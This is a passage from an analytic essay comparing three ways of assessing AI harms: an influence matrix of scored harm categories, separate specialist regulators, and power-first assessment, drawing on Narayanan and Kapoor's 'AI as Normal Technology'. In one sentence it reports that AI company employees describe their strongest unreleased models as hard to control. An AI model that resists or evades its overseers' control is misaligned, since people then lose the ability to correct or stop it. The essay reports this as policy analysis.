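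This conclusion depends on very small differences in the scores. If an analyst thinks that leaked personal details help attackers only a little, and lowers the score for privacy's effect on security from 2 to 1, privacy's row total falls to 5, equal to security's, and security's column total falls to 3. The net scores are then +2 for security and +1 for privacy, which reverses their order.

Indirect effects can change the order too. Security breaches score only 1 for their direct effect on misinformation, but they also worsen privacy (3), which worsens misinformation (2). Multiplying the scores along that chain gives 6, and the chain through labour adds 1 × 2 = 2. Adding up every two-step chain from each harm to a different one gives security 16 and privacy 14, even with the original scores. But multiplying assumes that a score of 2 means exactly twice as much influence as a score of 1, and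 the analysts may have meant only "somewhat more".

Leaving out a category can matter even more. The table has no row for dependence on a single supplier. Suppose the analysts add one and decide that dependence worsens security by 3, privacy and labour by 2 each, and bias and misinformation by 1 each, for a row total of 9. They also decide that job losses increase dependence by 2, because employers who have dismissed their staff cannot easily go back to doing the work by hand, and that privacy violations increase it by 1, because the supplier gains data that competitors lack.

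| Harm | Net score without dependence | Net score with dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on one supplier | – | +6 |
| Privacy | +2 | +1 |
| Labour | 0 | 0 |
| Bias | 0 | −1 |
| Security | +1 | −2 |
| Misinformation | −3 | −4 |

Dependence is now by far the strongest driver, and security has changed from a driver to an outcome. Analysts using the smaller table could have spent years repairing security breaches without asking why the supplier had so little reason to prevent them.

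The high score for dependence comes from invented numbers, so it is not evidence that dependence matters in the real world. Real analysts could get the result they wanted by scoring generously or, as the fault-tree experiments suggest, by splitting a favoured heading in two. The matrix also leaves out how likely or serious each harm is, and it has no place for remedies that backfire, such as toxic-language filters that also remove the speech of marginalised groups.

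### Why keep the categories apart

Laws mostly give people rights against particular kinds of harm. If a hiring tool rejects an applicant because of her ethnicity, she can bring a discrimination claim, and if she wins, the court knows what remedies it can order. Showing that power has shifted from applicants to employers doesn't show that anyone broke a rule. The Dutch data protection authority could fine the finance minister for the unlawful use of nationality data, but not for the parents' dependence on the state.

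Narrow claims are also easier to test. Two researchers who disagree about politics will get the same error rates if they test the same facial recognition system on the same photographs. But if they study whether AI has shifted power from workers to employers, they have to decide which workers to include and how to weigh a lower wage against more flexible hours, and if they decide differently, they could reach opposite conclusions from the same data.

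Specialists find problems that other people would miss. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool from the health software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in use it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis, so it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. Someone examining only the balance of power between Epic and its customers would probably not have discovered this.

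The most serious objection to starting from power may be that people disagree about whose power is dangerous. Kilian describes a dispute over open-weight models in which Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that restricting access to advanced models shifts power from individuals to a select few. Kilian accepts this concern as valid but worries that releasing the models in full gives hostile states and criminals more power. Better measurements would not settle the argument, because each side fears a different group.

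Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They apply this principle to policies based on fears of superintelligence, but it could apply equally to policies based on a contested theory of power. By contrast, people of almost any political persuasion want to keep their medical records private.

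Separate regulators can also be a safeguard. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend "polycentricity", which means having several regulators, ideally in competition, instead of one in charge of everything. If one of them makes a mistake or gives in to lobbying, the others may not. An office that collected everyone's findings and could act on all of them would itself concentrate power.

### AI as normal technology

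Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue that AI will transform society over decades, with people and institutions still in control. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to follow the same pattern as electricity and the internet. Researchers may develop new methods quickly, but companies then have to build products, and people have to reorganise their work around them. The benefits of electric power took nearly 40 years to appear in productivity statistics because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

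Narayanan and Kapoor observe that AI spreads particularly slowly where mistakes are dangerous, partly because bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration, which oversees medical devices, require evidence of safety. If they are right, specialist regulators have time to adapt, which supports strengthening existing institutions before building new ones to look at AI as a whole.

But the essay does not defend silos. Narayanan and Kapoor list concentration of power among the systemic risks of AI, alongside inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press. They write that if AI is a normal technology, these risks matter far more than catastrophic ones, because people and organisations will use AI to advance their own interests. They compare this view to Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, but they expect the damage to come mainly from ordinary capitalism and less from cyberattackers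 and other malicious groups, and they doubt that the damage would threaten humanity's survival.

A strong reason to compare categories is that a remedy for one harm can worsen another. Governments could require licences to build powerful AI, or ban open-weight models, to reduce the risk of losing control of a superintelligent system, but these measures would also protect large companies from competition. A safety team that looked only at loss of control might recommend licences, while a competition team might recommend making models as widely available as possible, which would increase the risk of losing control.

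Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that compromise or cost-benefit calculations can resolve this conflict, because they think nobody can soundly estimate the probability of a catastrophe. They prefer to start with policies that help whichever view is correct, such as early warning systems, mandatory incident reports and whistleblower protection. These policies would give both teams better information without requiring them to agree on a theory.

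Events since 2025 have supported some parts of the essay more than others. The effects of AI on American productivity are still small, as Narayanan and Kapoor expected. But AI has advanced much further than the chatbots and exam results they discussed. They also described catastrophic misalignment as by far the most speculative risk, and it looks less speculative now that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI say their strongest unreleased models are hard to control.

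*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, makes the more general objection that gradual effects at first would not show that AI is like earlier technologies. Regulators who relied on a slow start could have less time than they thought.

Specialist regulators do not need to settle this dispute before they act. A review on the legal website Jotwell notes that the essay's argument does not extend to laws against harms AI already causes, such as misinformation, deepfakes and job losses.

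### Replies to the defence

The legal argument is weaker than it looks, because some laws already deal with power, as competition law did in the Bundeskartellamt's case against Meta. The argument still applies where no such law exists, as with the Dutch benefits office. Competition law also allows a company to become dominant by making a better product.

Claims about power can also be narrow enough to test. "This hospital could replace its scan-reading software within six months without cancelling any scans" is about as precise as a statement about error rates, and people could check it regardless of their views on capitalism. They could also check what share of automated decisions officials reverse on appeal. The charge of vagueness applies to statements such as "AI companies have too much power", which an assessor would have to break down into smaller claims before investigating.

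Miceli and colleagues would reply that the usual categories are political too, because what counts as bias depends on somebody's values. A police force makes a political choice when it tests a facial recognition system for unequal error rates but does not ask whether it should have the system at all. This criticism is fair, but it does not make assessments of power any more neutral. It would partly help if people with different politics agreed on the questions before anyone collected the answers.

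The argument about specialists is the strongest one for separate categories, but specialists can be kept even if their findings are combined. Governments that introduced macroprudential supervision after 2008 kept the supervisors who examined individual banks. Getting specialists to cooperate may be harder. The newsletter post *AI is Both* describes people who work on discrimination and people who work on misuse as using different tools, talking past one another and distrusting one another's methods. This is one writer's experience, but it suggests that giving teams access to each other's files would achieve little unless they also learned to interpret them.

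### What each approach would find

In the case of the scan-reading software, an assessor who started from power would ask the hospital's managers what would happen if they rejected the supplier's next contract, and would probably discover the hospital's dependence on the supplier in one conversation. But specialists would find no harm to report, so analysts using a five-harm influence matrix would have nothing to connect.

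The power-first assessor would do much worse with a tool like Epic's, whose flaw was in its data. If a security breach led to leaks, and the leaks led to targeted disinformation, the analysts with the link map would be most likely to see the whole chain.

| | Starting from power | Mapping links | Separate categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What it detects best** | Lost ability to refuse, appeal or switch, even where nobody has suffered harm | Harms that worsen one another, and shared causes that analysts have thought to include | Specific harms and how serious they are |
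| **What it may miss** | Technical faults | Anything without a row of its own | Effects that cross headings, and dependence that has done no harm yet |
| **Main costs** | Interviews, access to commercial information, political disputes | Many uncertain judgements | Duplicated work, and remedies that conflict |
| **What would count against it** | Assessors with different politics disagree about the same cases, or find no more lost alternatives than specialists do | Independent teams rank the drivers differently, or reducing the top driver leaves the other harms unchanged | Separate teams miss more shifts in power than joint ones and are no better at finding specific harms |

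Mapping the links between the MIT repository's subdomains would take a lot of expert time. Influence can run in either direction, so each of the 276 pairs would need two scores, 552 in total. At five minutes per score, one expert would need 46 hours, and several experts would have to score the pairs independently to show whether the results were reliable.

Researchers could test all three approaches on the same material. They could collect records from, say, 60 organisations that use AI, and have a separate panel first establish which ones had lost the ability to change supplier or reverse decisions. A different team would apply each approach to the records without knowing the panel's findings. The sample should include many organisations where power had not shifted, because a team told to look for shifts in power may report some that did not happen.
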